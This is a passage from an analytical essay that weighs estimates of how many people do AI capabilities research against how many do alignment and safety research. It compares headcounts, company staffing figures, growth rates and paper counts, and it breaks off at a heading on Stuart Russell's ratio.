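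For data scientists the share was 52%, so the method counts roughly half of all American data scientists as AI developers. The method assumes that people already in an occupation do the same mix of work that employers are advertising for. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita acknowledge that nobody has tested this directly for AI roles. If companies are adding AI jobs faster than other jobs, AI jobs will be overrepresented in recent advertisements, which pushes the estimate up.

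Most of these 519,000 people are probably not researchers in the ordinary sense. Data scientists and data engineers are the largest groups, and the count includes vice presidents of engineering as well as project managers who contribute directly to development. It covers both people who train new models and people who build applications on existing ones.

*Talent in, talent out*, a study by the think tank interface of how AI workers move between countries, covers more than 1.6 million technical AI professionals worldwide, excluding China's domestic workforce for lack of data. Very few of these people are trying to build a more capable general model, so counting them all as capabilities researchers would inflate the ratio, to more than 5,000 for each of Aschenbrenner's 300 alignment researchers.

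### Authors and specialists

Counting authors is closer to counting researchers. *Global AI Talent Map* (2026), a recruitment company's guide, cites news reports of about 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States, 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany. These three countries total about 319,500, over three times Aschenbrenner's world total. But an author count can include a student who wrote one paper and left the field, or a hospital doctor who helped with a single study, and an inventor may have done no research beyond one patent.

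Restricting the count to leading conferences makes it far smaller. BetaKit's *Element AI report shows artificial intelligence talent leaving Canada* reports 22,400 authors worldwide at top AI conferences in 2018. About 4,000 of them, or 18%, had done research with a notable impact on the field.

That total came from Element AI, a Canadian company that sold AI software and published several estimates of the world's AI talent. Its changing numbers show how much depends on the definition. In 2017 it estimated that fewer than 10,000 people had the skills to create machine learning systems. Tencent, the Chinese internet company, answered in December with 200,000 to 300,000 researchers and industry practitioners. IndustryWeek's *Just How Shallow is the Artificial Intelligence Talent Pool?* describes how Element AI then produced three more figures in 2018:

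- About 5,000 people were at the cutting edge of research, publishing papers and presenting at academic conferences.
- About 22,000 had earned a PhD since 2015 and had LinkedIn profiles that mentioned both a relevant technical field, such as deep learning, and suitable programming skills.
- At most 90,000 had the right skills regardless of when they had earned their PhD.

Element AI explained that its earlier figure of fewer than 10,000 covered only people active at academic AI conferences in the previous seven years. It also accepted that its searches favoured Western and English-language sources and might miss experts in China and Japan. IndustryWeek pointed out that the company had a commercial reason to make talent look scarce, since customers who doubted they could hire their own experts might buy its services instead. Element AI's chief executive said the aim was to persuade governments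 and universities to train more people.

By early 2019, Element AI (2019) had raised its count of self-identified specialists from 22,064 to 36,524, an increase of 66% in about a year. Some of that was probably real growth, but a count of online profiles also rises when people add "deep learning" to existing ones. Over the same period, the company expanded its separate count of conference authors from three conferences to 21.

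The following year's report, Element AI (2020), changed the definitions again by adding machine learning engineers and people in technical implementation and data architecture. It also stopped using conferences to count researchers, because limited places hid the field's growth, and instead used papers they had posted online before formal publication. Even with this wider definition, it found that few people employed in the AI industry were doing fundamental research. These reports are too old to give a current count, and their definitions changed too often to give a reliable growth rate.

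### Researchers at frontier AI companies

Most of the best-known new models now come from a small number of companies. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, industry alone produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models released in 2025, and academia alone produced one. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. The research group Epoch AI selects models for advancing the state of the art, for historical importance or for being widely cited, so the list does not cover every model. It still supports starting with the research staff of a few companies when studying the speed of frontier progress.

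Frontier AI companies' published staff totals are useful for comparing safety teams with whole companies, but they mix researchers with salespeople, lawyers and everyone else. Job advertisements give some idea of the mix. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) found that research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI in early March 2026, while sales and related work made up 31% and 28%. OpenAI's 21 openings in chip development were 3% of its list, which implies about 700 openings in all and perhaps 50 in research.

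These percentages describe hiring, and a company's existing staff may look different. Denain and Hutcheson warn that 20 open roles could belong to a large, growing team or to one that does not exist yet, and that a single advertisement might lead to ten hires or none. A company that hired its researchers first and is now building a sales force would advertise mostly for salespeople while still employing many researchers. Multiplying total staff by 7% or 12% could therefore greatly underestimate the number of researchers.

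Job titles are a weak guide too. *The AI Roles Continuum* (Piskala, 2026) looked at public job descriptions and hiring practices at leading laboratories and technology companies. It found that research scientists, research engineers, applied scientists and machine learning engineers now have overlapping duties and share skills such as running large training jobs and designing careful experiments. Counting only "research scientists" would miss many people who make models more capable.

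Other roles are harder to place. Denain and Hutcheson found Anthropic hiring people to build the simulated environments in which models practise new skills, and xAI advertising 27 jobs in producing or labelling data. Building training environments clearly counts as capabilities work, since it aims to make models able to do more. Chip design also counts if the chips are meant to make AI cheaper to run. Labelling data helps train models, but few people would call labellers researchers.

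The narrowest definition would count only the people credited in the technical report on a particular frontier model. This ties each person to a real system, but nobody appears to have combined these lists across companies and removed duplicates. Each company decides whom to credit, and a list may include safety testers or legal staff while omitting people whose earlier experiments made the model possible. Companies have also become less open about how they build their models. Stanford HAI notes that several of the most resource-intensive recent models were released without details such as the size of their training data.

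### The figure of under 10,000

In its current career guide, 80,000 Hours estimates that there are "probably under 10,000 human researchers" working on frontier AI. The guide is undated, but some of its notes link to web pages archived in January 2026, so the estimate probably describes the workforce around then. Element AI's similar figure from 2017 is unrelated, since it was meant to cover everyone able to create machine learning systems.

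80,000 Hours cites no source for the estimate and does not explain who counts as working on frontier AI. The nearest note in the guide supports a different number, the millions of AI workers that OpenAI could run on its own computers. The guide compares the two numbers to show how much the research workforce would grow if AI systems could do research. A rough upper limit is enough for that comparison, because a million AI workers would outnumber the human researchers by at least 100 to 1 whether there were 10,000 humans or 2,000. But the ratio of alignment researchers to capabilities researchers would be five times higher with 2,000 capabilities researchers than with 10,000.

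The estimate of 10,000 is still plausible. Stanford HAI's chart of notable models in 2025 names 20 organisations, including a few universities, which would need an average of 500 frontier researchers each to reach that total. Google could easily have more than 500, while a university group would have far fewer. This only shows that the estimate is roughly the right size. It is the best available for frontier researchers because the alternatives count other people, but it should be treated as an informed guess.

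| Who counts | Estimate | Area and date | Source and method |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in AI-related occupations | Nearly 28 million | US, 2026 | CSET's previous method, by occupation |
| Technical AI professionals | Over 1.6 million | World except China's domestic workforce, recent years | interface, from workforce data |
| AI development workers | About 519,000 | US, March 2026 | Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita, from job advertisements and employee profiles |
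| AI authors and inventors | About 220,520 | US, reported in 2026 | *Global AI Talent Map*, from news reports |
| Self-identified AI specialists | 36,524 | World, early 2019 | Element AI, from online searches |
| Authors at top AI conferences | 22,400 | World, 2018 | BetaKit, reporting Element AI's count |
| Frontier AI researchers | Probably under 10,000 | World, about January 2026 | 80,000 Hours, no method given |
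| Contributors named in frontier models' technical reports | No reliable total | | |

### Choosing a count

The broad count suits Aschenbrenner's argument that machine learning is a large pool of potential recruits for alignment. A researcher who has spent five years on medical imaging knows how to train models and run experiments, and could learn to do the same for alignment, so they belong in this count even though their present work has no effect on frontier AI. The pool may well be larger than 100,000, but the headcount does not show how many of these people would be willing to move to alignment or would be good at it.

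The narrow count is much better for claims about the speed of frontier progress. If alignment researchers are in a race with the people building more powerful general systems, the relevant count is the thousands who build those systems, because the tens of thousands who apply machine learning to other problems are mostly not in that race. Replacing 100,000 with 10,000 cuts the number of capabilities researchers per alignment researcher by a factor of ten, a larger change than most of the disputes about the alignment count would make.

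The narrow count leaves out some contributors. Academics publish methods that companies later adopt, and engineers elsewhere write widely used software. One way to include them is to give each outsider a fraction of the weight of a frontier researcher, much as Leech did for academics whose work might help with safety. Suppose there are 10,000 frontier researchers and 90,000 others. If the others each contribute 5% as much, the total equals 14,500 frontier researchers. If they contribute 20% as much, it equals 28,000. Nobody has measured the right fraction, but counting all 100,000 equally would mean assuming that a radiology researcher contributes as much to frontier progress as a member of OpenAI's training team.

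Someone who only wants to show that the alignment field is small does not need to count capabilities researchers. Six hundred people is a small number for a worldwide research field, whether there are 10,000 capabilities researchers or a million.

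## Matching the two counts in scope and date

A headcount ratio is informative only if both counts cover the same population, kinds of job and year, and use the same criteria for classifying work. If the capabilities count includes university departments, for example, the alignment count should include them too. If students count as capabilities researchers because their work might one day help a frontier AI company, students whose work might one day help alignment should count as alignment researchers.

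The 300:1 ratio breaks this rule, mainly because its criteria are stricter for alignment researchers than for capabilities researchers. The 300 worked on technical AI safety roughly full time, while the 100,000 researched machine learning for any purpose. Someone who studies why image classifiers fail on blurred photographs would be among the 100,000 but not the 300, even though Leech would give that work some credit for helping with alignment.

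The two counts also use different units. McAleese tried to count full-time equivalents to reach his 300, while Aschenbrenner's 100,000 is a number of individuals, including professors who spend most of the week teaching. The dates are a smaller problem, since the 100,000 is based on conference attendance in 2021 and the 300 is for 2022.

### Broad and narrow ratios

Anyone who keeps the broad capabilities count needs an equally broad alignment count. If 2% of the 100,000 work on making AI systems safe or reliable in some sense, there are 2,000 people on the alignment side and 98,000 on the other, a ratio of 49:1. The 2% is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. The ratio would be 99:1 at 1% and 19:1 at 5%.

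The alternative is to keep the narrow alignment count and narrow the capabilities count to match. The 80,000 Hours career guide gives figures of under 10,000 frontier researchers and around 1,000 people working on alignment and control, a ratio of under 10:1. The table compares this with Aschenbrenner's ratio and some other combinations of the same counts.

| Capabilities count | Alignment count | Ratio | What still does not match |
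|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 machine learning researchers (Aschenbrenner, 2023) | 300 technical FTE (McAleese, 2022) | 333:1 | Machine learning research of any kind against full-time safety research; people against FTE |
| 100,000 machine learning researchers (Aschenbrenner, 2023) | 604 technical FTE (McAleese, 2025) | 166:1 | As above, and the alignment count is more than two years newer |
| Under 10,000 frontier researchers (80,000 Hours, about January 2026) | About 1,000 people (80,000 Hours) | Under 10:1 | The alignment count includes non-technical staff and people far from any frontier AI company |
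| Under 10,000 frontier researchers | 604 technical FTE (McAleese, 2025) | Under 17:1 | The alignment count still covers universities and nonprofits |
| Under 10,000 frontier researchers | 85 technical FTE at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (McAleese, 2025) | Under 118:1 | The capabilities count covers more companies, and the 85 is probably too low |

The ratio of under 10:1 is a fairer comparison than 333:1, but it is too low because the guide's 1,000 includes non-technical staff and its count of frontier researchers does not. Replacing the 1,000 with McAleese's 604 technical FTE corrects this and raises the upper limit to 17:1.

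The two counts still cover different populations. The 604 alignment researchers work all over the world, many of them in universities and nonprofits, while frontier researchers are concentrated in a few companies. One way to correct for this is to add the other 90,000 machine learning researchers to the capabilities count at a reduced weight. The ratio is 24:1 if each added researcher counts for 5% of a frontier researcher and 46:1 if each counts for 20%. A consistent count would also add outside academics to the alignment side at a reduced weight, which would lower the ratio.

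Restricting both counts to frontier AI companies raises the ratio. McAleese attributed only 85 technical safety researchers to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined, so the ratio could be as high as 118:1. His company figures are probably too low, and doubling them would halve the ratio. Even so, matching the counts does not always reduce the imbalance. Worldwide, a ratio in the tens is much easier to defend than one in the hundreds, although it depends on an unsourced estimate of the number of frontier researchers.

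### Two ratios for OpenAI

Aschenbrenner's figures for OpenAI have the same fault on a smaller scale. He compared about 7 people on the scalable alignment team with roughly 400 employees, a ratio of 57:1. Seven months earlier, OpenAI employee Jacob Hilton (not the Benjamin Hilton who counted safety researchers for 80,000 Hours) had published a breakdown of the company's researchers by type of work. His *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (2022) lists about 100 people in capabilities research, 30 in alignment and 15 in policy, or a little over three capabilities researchers for each alignment researcher.

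A survey of the alignment field later that month listed the same split and linked to Jacob Hilton's post, so the two are one piece of evidence. Hilton was well placed to know the numbers, though he called the categories loose because people on different teams often worked together. OpenAI's chief executive and chief technology officer reviewed a draft, so they could correct mistakes but also influence how the company came across. In March 2026 Hilton added a note saying that many claims in the post no longer held, so his figures are useful only for 2022.

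Aschenbrenner's ratio of 57:1 is about 17 times Jacob Hilton's ratio of 3.3:1, and two differences of roughly equal size explain the gap. Aschenbrenner used all 400 employees where Hilton used 100 capabilities researchers, a factor of 4. He also used 7 people on scalable alignment where Hilton used 30 alignment researchers, a factor of 4.3.

The only clear mistake is counting all 400 employees as capabilities researchers. Jacob Hilton estimated that about half of the people at OpenAI in 2022 were researchers. A company can hire lawyers and accountants without making its models more capable, so they do not belong in the count.

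The choice between 7 and 30 depends on the question. Besides the scalable alignment team, OpenAI had a practical alignment team, which tried to make the company's existing products behave well. Aschenbrenner was worried about future systems, which gave him a reason to leave out the practical work. Some of that work also fits the definition of capabilities research. InstructGPT, which Jacob Hilton lists among the company's alignment projects, trained a language model to follow instructions, and a model that follows instructions is more useful as well as better behaved.

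A fairer version of Aschenbrenner's comparison would compare the 7 with capabilities researchers alone. The 145 researchers Jacob Hilton counted were half of OpenAI, so the company had about 290 people in August 2022. If capabilities research grew at the same rate as the company, which had expanded to 400 people by March 2023, it employed about 138 people by then, and the ratio was about 20:1. That is still a large imbalance, but only about a third of the published ratio.

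Part-time work also complicates the count. Jacob Hilton wrote that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had recently started spending half his time on safety. He adds half a person to each side in a count of full-time equivalents, but could appear on either side or both in a count of people.

### Safety staff at four companies

A newer comparison covers OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short commentary on Olson's Bloomberg column of 18 March 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, reports that the four companies employed more than 11,000 people, of whom roughly 373, or 3.4%, worked full time on safety. That is about 29 employees for each safety worker.

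These numbers are second-hand and rough. Olson called the count "a rough estimate", and Mentat notes that it has no published method and no definition of a safety role. A count of "safety" staff could include alignment researchers as well as people who test models for dangerous behaviour, deal with abusive users or write policy.

Mentat also gives figures of about 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. Subtracting these from 373 leaves about 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which is about 2.4 times the 70 technical safety researchers McAleese had estimated for those two companies six months earlier. For OpenAI, the newer count is about 13 times his estimate of 15. A gap that large at one company suggests that the two counts used different definitions there, although McAleese may also have missed people.

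Earlier figures for OpenAI are just as hard to compare. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked there from 2022 until April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 staff had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 were left by that August. It is far more likely that he was counting a narrower group than that OpenAI's safety staff grew more than twelvefold, from 16 to 200, in 19 months.

His account also shows why it matters which population is counted. A researcher who leaves OpenAI for a safety job at a university reduces the company's count of alignment researchers but not the world's, while one who leaves the field reduces both. The company's ratio changes by the same amount in either case.

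The larger problem with the 3.4% is that it is a share of all staff. Olson described an imbalance between safety roles and the money spent on making systems more powerful, but most employees at a large AI company do not do capabilities research. The job advertisements that Denain and Hutcheson studied do not show what share of existing staff are researchers. If it was a quarter across the four companies, they had about 2,750 researchers. Counting all of them as capabilities researchers gives about 7 for each of the 373 safety staff, or about 32 for each of McAleese's 85.

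The second result is close to the original 29:1. Both sides were too big, because the capabilities count included all staff and the alignment count included every kind of safety worker, so the errors may have roughly cancelled. We can't tell whether they did without a breakdown by job.

Growth in other departments can distort the ratio, as it did at Anthropic. Aschenbrenner's estimates for 2023 imply four or five employees for each person working on alignment or interpretability. By February 2026 the company had about 2,000 employees (Olson 2026, *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees*), and dividing by McAleese's 40 gives 50:1. The priority of alignment may well have fallen, but by much less than this tenfold change suggests, because Anthropic had built a large business in the meantime. If a quarter of its staff were researchers, it had 460 other researchers for those 40, or fewer than 12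 each.

OpenAI's hiring plans could distort its ratio in the same way. Evans (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the company intended to grow from 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of 2026, adding staff in every function. If it kept 200 safety staff, the number of employees per safety staff member would rise from about 23 to 40. The number of capabilities researchers per safety staff member would rise by the same proportion only if research grew as fast as the rest of the company.

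Asking every company the same questions could give better figures. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which grades companies on how they manage the risks of advanced AI, already includes a 34-question survey of this kind, and the institute said it would publish the answers in full. But companies can ignore the survey or skip questions. The institute's *AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025) shows that OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI replied in July 2025, while Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek did not.

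Participation was only a little better a year later. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that five of nine companies completed the survey for the July 2026 index and that xAI was among the four that did not respond. Neither round could therefore have supplied matching staff counts for the four companies in Olson's column. The most useful answer from each company would be a breakdown like Jacob Hilton's, which counts only researchers and sorts them by the kind of work they do.

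### Updating a ratio

When both sides are growing, a ratio goes out of date, and updating only one side makes it less accurate. Dividing Aschenbrenner's 100,000 machine learning researchers by McAleese's 604 gives 166:1, half of the 2023 ratio. This makes alignment appear to be catching up, because the calculation assumes that the number of machine learning researchers did not change for two and a half years. If that number had grown by 35% a year, it would have reached about 212,000 by September 2025, and the ratio would have been about 350:1.

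The correct method is to multiply the ratio, for each year that passes, by

(1 + capabilities growth) / (1 + alignment growth)

If capabilities research grows by 35% a year and alignment research by 21%, the ratio between them is multiplied each year by 1.35 / 1.21, or about 1.116, a rise of 11.6%. Subtracting one growth rate from the other would give 14%, which is too high. Over three years, the ratio would rise by about 39% (1.116³ ≈ 1.39), from 333:1 to about 463:1, even though the alignment field had grown by 77%.

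The 21% growth rate comes from a curve in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, which McAleese fitted to estimates going back to 2010. The curve fits recent years poorly. Starting from 300 researchers in 2022, growth of 21% a year would give 531 by 2025, but he counted 604. His unrounded totals, 277 in 2022 and 604 in 2025, give growth of about 30% a year. Adding the 140 or so FTE at groups missing from the earlier table to the 2022 total lowers the growth rate to 13%, which is probably too low because that correction is probably too large.

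The 35% figure has weaker support. It is the midpoint of the 30 to 40% range that a commenter on McAleese's 2025 post suggested for the capabilities field. The commenter relied on evidence from another article: OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, Anthropic and DeepMind had each more than tripled, and the number of machine learning papers published each year had been doubling roughly every two years.

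These figures imply annual growth of 78% for OpenAI over four years, 32% for a tripling over the same period, and 41% for a doubling every two years. The staff totals also include sales and product support staff. Suppose half of OpenAI's 300 employees did research in 2021, the share Jacob Hilton reported a year later. If a quarter of the 3,000 did research in 2025, the number of researchers grew by about 50% a year. If only a tenth did, it grew by 19% a year, more slowly than McAleese's curve for alignment.

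Counting papers avoids including sales staff, but it measures output. The number of papers can double even if the number of researchers doesn't, because each person may write more or work with more co-authors. The number of safety papers has risen too, so a growth rate based on papers for one side should be compared with a rate based on papers for the other.

The update is uncertain because different plausible growth rates give very different results. The ratio does not change if capabilities and alignment both grow by 30% a year, but it rises by 90% in three years if capabilities grows by 40% a year and alignment by 13%. The 39% rise in the worked example lies between these results, but the evidence for it is not much better than the evidence for the other two.

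A growth rate should also cover the same group as the count it is used to update. The commenter's staff figures came from three frontier AI companies, which have probably grown faster than machine learning as a whole. Applying a rate based on those figures to Aschenbrenner's 100,000 assumes that university departments and hospital research groups grew as quickly as OpenAI. The rate is better suited to updating the count of frontier researchers.

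If there were 10,000 frontier researchers at the start of 2026 and their number had grown by 35% a year, there were about 4,100 three years earlier. With 300 alignment researchers at that time, the ratio would have been about 14:1, compared with 17:1 for the newer counts. If growth was 20% a year instead, there would have been about 5,800 frontier researchers in early 2023, and the ratio would have fallen from 19:1 to 17:1. The break-even growth rate is about 26% a year, which would have doubled the number of frontier researchers in three years, as McAleese's count of alignment researchers did. If much of that doubling came from better counting, the break-even rate is lower and the imbalance is more likely to have grown.

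## Checking the ratio against papers and money

Counting published papers can check the headcounts without guessing who works where. Anyone can write a rule for what counts as a safety paper, apply it to every paper in a database and let others inspect the result. Both sides of the ratio then come from the same population and the same years, unlike the two sides of the 300:1 ratio.

The ratio of papers equals the ratio of researchers only if both groups publish papers at the same rate. Safety researchers often publish blog posts instead. If capabilities researchers write twice as many papers per person, a field with 11 capabilities papers for each safety paper has 5.5 capabilities researchers for each safety researcher.

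The bigger problem is that paper counts miss unpublished research. An AI company that finds a cheaper way to train models has good reason to hide it from competitors, but much less reason to hide a new test for deceptive behaviour. Suppose a company completes 900 capabilities projects and 100 safety projects, and publishes 90 of the former and 80 of the latter. Counting its papers would give a ratio of about 1:1, while the true ratio is 9:1. Paper counts therefore probably understate the imbalance at frontier AI companies, and outsiders can't tell by how much.

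### Safety's share of all AI papers

The largest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at CSET. ETO defines AI safety research as work on making AI systems do their intended jobs in real conditions with few harmful side effects. This includes alignment with human values, but also robustness, bias, explaining AI decisions and testing systems in use. For example, it would include studies of why a hiring program favours men or why a self-driving car misreads road signs in the rain.

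CSET staff labelled a sample of articles according to this definition. ETO then wrote simple rules, many based on keywords, for guessing whether an article was about safety, and kept the rules that were correct for at least 74% of the articles they picked out. It trained a classifier on the guesses and ran it on every English-language AI article in its database.

ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, or about 2% of AI research. That is 49 other articles for each safety article. The number of safety articles published per year grew by 312% over the period, but AI research as a whole was growing too. Safety articles were cited more often, 28 times on average versus 16 for all AI articles. Weighting each article by its citations would raise safety's share from 2% to about 3.5%.

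In 2026 ETO extended its figures to 2019–2024 (*Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*). The new country tables allow a rough calculation of safety's share of AI articles. Authors at American organisations contributed to 11,829 safety articles, which ETO gives as 21% of the world total, implying about 56,000 worldwide. Authors at Chinese organisations contributed to 459,932 AI articles of all kinds, which ETO gives as 25%, implying about 1.84 million worldwide. Safety's share was therefore about 3%, a ratio of about 32 other AI articles to each safety article.

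The rise from 2% to 3% may be smaller than it looks. The two periods overlap by five years, and a share of 2.4% would round to 2%. The differences between countries are larger. Safety articles made up about 4.5% of AI articles with American authors and 1.5% of those with Chinese authors, although according to ETO's *Documentation*, the data leave out much of what Chinese researchers publish in Chinese.

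ETO's definition is much broader than alignment research. The ten companies with the most safety articles include Robert Bosch, a German maker of car parts and household appliances, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The definition also leaves out some alignment work, because it excludes research agendas and is less likely to count papers that mainly reframe a problem, as some theoretical alignment papers do.

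The best-known estimate of safety's share of AI papers is also based on ETO's data. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), published in *Science* in May 2024, states that an estimated 1 to 3% of AI publications were on safety. The ratio of other AI publications to safety publications was therefore between 99:1 and 32:1.

They cited ETO's online almanac, which they consulted in February 2024, and Toner and Acharya's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (2022), a CSET report on robustness, interpretability and reward learning (getting a system to learn what people want it to do). ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, which gives an early edition of the almanac's figures, put the share at 2%, based on about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022.

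Both sources came from CSET, and Acharya also co-wrote the Science paper, so the 1 to 3% does not independently confirm ETO's 2%. The 1 to 3% is also easy to misread, because Bengio and colleagues were writing about extreme risks, including the loss of human control over AI, but most of the papers ETO counts as safety research need not have anything to do with those risks.

### Safety papers at leading conferences

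A group of researchers produced a narrower count in 2026. They gave a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers that three leading machine learning conferences had accepted since 2019. The conferences were ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. The model put each paper into one of four classes:

- AI safety, meaning risks from frontier or misaligned systems
- truthfulness, reliability and explainability
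- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities

Many papers that ETO would count as safety research belong in the second or third class here. The researchers published their instructions to the model and its reasoning for each paper, so readers can check individual classifications.

| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Safety share | Other papers per safety paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 0.3% | 299 |
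| 2020 | 3,669 | 26 | 0.7% | 140 |
| 2021 | 4,674 | 31 | 0.7% | 150 |
| 2022 | 4,998 | 48 | 1.0% | 103 |
| 2023 | 6,619 | 101 | 1.5% | 65 |
| 2024 | 8,905 | 370 | 4.2% | 23 |
| 2025 | 12,249 | 744 | 6.1% | 15 |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 11,979 | 999 | 8.3% | 11 |

The ratio of other papers to safety papers fell from about 103:1 in 2022 to about 11:1 in 2026. The 2026 figures exclude NeurIPS, but this probably makes little difference, since safety's share was similar at all three conferences. As with the broad headcounts, many of the non-safety papers have little to do with frontier AI.

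The paper ratio for 2022, the year of McAleese's estimate of 300 technical researchers, was about a third of Aschenbrenner's headcount ratio. The two measures have since moved further apart. Conferences accepted more than 15 times as many safety papers in 2025 as in 2022, while McAleese's count of researchers only doubled.

Some of that difference may come from changes in what researchers study and how they describe it. Once chatbots became a main subject of machine learning, many researchers began studying how to make them refuse dangerous requests or resist manipulation, and the classifier would label much of this work as safety research. Researchers may also have started describing ordinary work in the language of safety as the subject became popular. The classifier would have trouble detecting this because it uses only titles and abstracts.

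The subjects of the papers matter too. Of the 2,328 safety papers, 657 were on interpretability, the largest subject, and 457 were on alignment training, the second largest. Only 164 were on scalable oversight, the supervision problem that Aschenbrenner considered the core difficulty. Over the whole period, there were 339 other papers for each one on scalable oversight.

The count also misses much of the safety work, which comes out in workshops, preprints, reports and blog posts. It includes only nine papers on control from eight years, although people in the field treat control as an established line of research.

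### Authors outside safety organisations

The same researchers searched the full text of the safety papers for ties to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. They looked at authors' affiliations and acknowledgments, and used a language model to check each match. They could retrieve 954 of the 999 papers from 2026, and 150 of those (16%) had a tie to anyone on the list. In 2019, five of nine papers did. The researchers estimated that they had missed about 10% of affiliations, which would raise the 2026 share only to 17 or 18%.

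This is a serious problem for headcounts built from lists of organisations, such as McAleese's. The other 804 papers came from people who would appear in his table only if they belonged to one of the university groups he included. Most of the recent growth in conference papers on safety has come from people such a list is likely to miss.

The true alignment count is not necessarily six times McAleese's. A professor with one safety paper may have spent most of the year on something else, and people at safety organisations do a lot of work that never goes to a conference. If each of the 804 papers took one person a year, they would represent about 800 FTE, more than his entire count of 604. If each took one person three months, they would represent about 200. Nobody has measured the real figure, but either amount would change the headcount ratio considerably. The finding strengthens the case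 that 604 was too low, at least if you count academics who work on safety part of the time.

### Reconciling the different shares

Safety's share of papers is about 3% in ETO's data and 8.3% in the conference data. The two figures differ mostly because ETO's covers six years and the conference figure covers only 2026. From 2019 to 2024, the same years ETO covers, 585 of 31,566 conference papers were on safety, a ratio of 53:1. Their share was 1.9%, which is smaller than the share in ETO's data.

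ETO's broader definition probably explains why its share is higher for those years, but the two counts also cover different research. ETO includes every English-language AI article in its database. About 10% of those from 2019 to 2024, nearly 200,000 articles, were about medicine. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS publish more work on machine learning methods. Separating the effects of definition and venue would require applying the same definition to both collections.

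A third count shows how much the ratio depends on which research is included. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) looked only at papers on generative AI from five leading companies and six American universities. It classed 1,178 of 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025 as safety and reliability research, which is 12%, or seven other papers for each safety paper. This count is more relevant to frontier AI than ETO's because it leaves out most of the medical imaging and robotics papers that add to ETO's non-safety total. But including reliability brings in a good deal of work that is not about alignment.

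The yearly conference figures are the most useful of the three counts for judging how alignment's position has changed, because they use one fairly narrow definition throughout. They support a ratio of roughly 11:1 among papers at leading conferences in 2026. None of the counts can support a ratio for frontier AI companies, because those companies leave too much unpublished.

### Papers and blog posts from AI companies

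In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Lennart Finke tried to measure the balance between safety and capabilities research at three companies from their public output. Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog from 2016 to 2025, 86 from Anthropic's from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, which started in 2023. Finke used a Gemini model to estimate, from each title, the probability that the item was about safety, capabilities or something else, and then estimated how each company's safety share had changed over time.

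The results did not match the companies' reputations. OpenAI's share was rising and Google DeepMind's seemed to be rising slightly, while Anthropic's was clearly falling. Finke thought that people judging OpenAI and Anthropic only by their current output might rank them equally. He cautioned, however, that Anthropic might just be talking more about its products, and that a post on a company's front page and an entry in a paper index represent different amounts of work.

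A reader also pointed out that Anthropic puts many of its safety posts on a separate alignment site, which Finke had not searched. He agreed and said he would need to make a second version. The omission makes Anthropic's share too low. It could also explain some of the decline if the company moved more of its safety posts to that site over time.

The other objection is harder to address. A commenter argued that what matters is the share of frontier language model work that goes to safety, and that companies publish little of this work. Google DeepMind's research in other sciences is safe to publish, so counting it makes the company's safety share look low compared with companies that do little such research. Finke had expected successful capabilities results to appear after a delay of about six months. The commenter replied that companies rarely share research that improves their frontier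 models, although many still publish commercially useful safety work.

If that is right, collecting more papers would not help. Finke proposed using preprints and weighting them by the number of authors. This would better measure the effort behind published work but would still miss everything the companies keep private. ETO says it cannot know how much hidden research its own data misses. Semafor, writing about a CSET study of safety papers, expected technology companies to keep private what they learned from their largest systems.

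ETO's company figures fit this explanation but do not prove it. From 2019 to 2024, 326 of Microsoft's 4,641 AI articles were on safety, or 7%. Meta's share was also 7%, more than twice the share for AI research as a whole. These companies may do more safety research than universities, or they may publish a larger part of what they do.

Counting only safety papers avoids the problem of missing capabilities work, but without a matching count of capabilities projects there is no ratio. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, covers 80 papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024 on making AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents. These companies are among those with the most to spend on the problem, and together they produced fewer than three such papers a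 month.

### Tristan Harris's 30:1

One widely repeated ratio appears to be based on papers. Tristan Harris co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns on the harms of technology. According to Omoro's *Tristan Harris at the AI for Good Global Summit*, he said at the United Nations event that 30 people were publishing papers on AI capabilities for every one publishing papers on AI safety.

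In a talk with his co-founder Aza Raskin in early 2023, shortly before the release of GPT-4, Harris had described a "30 to one gap" between people building AI systems and people working on safety. He gives no source in the transcript The Singju Post published. At the summit, he applied the same ratio to people writing papers.

A ratio of 30:1 is reasonable as a claim about papers. It means a safety share of 3.2%, close to the top of the range in Bengio and colleagues' paper and to the 3% from ETO's newer data. But Harris was talking about authors. If a safety paper has six authors and a capabilities paper has three, they count equally in a ratio of papers, but the safety paper counts twice as much in a ratio of authors.

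The ratio is also possible as a claim about people building AI. With 300 alignment researchers in 2022, it would require 9,000 people building AI, far fewer than Aschenbrenner's 100,000. It would fit a count limited to frontier AI, but there is no sign that Harris reached it that way. The ratio should not be used as evidence for any of the headcounts.

### Stuart Russell's 2,000:1

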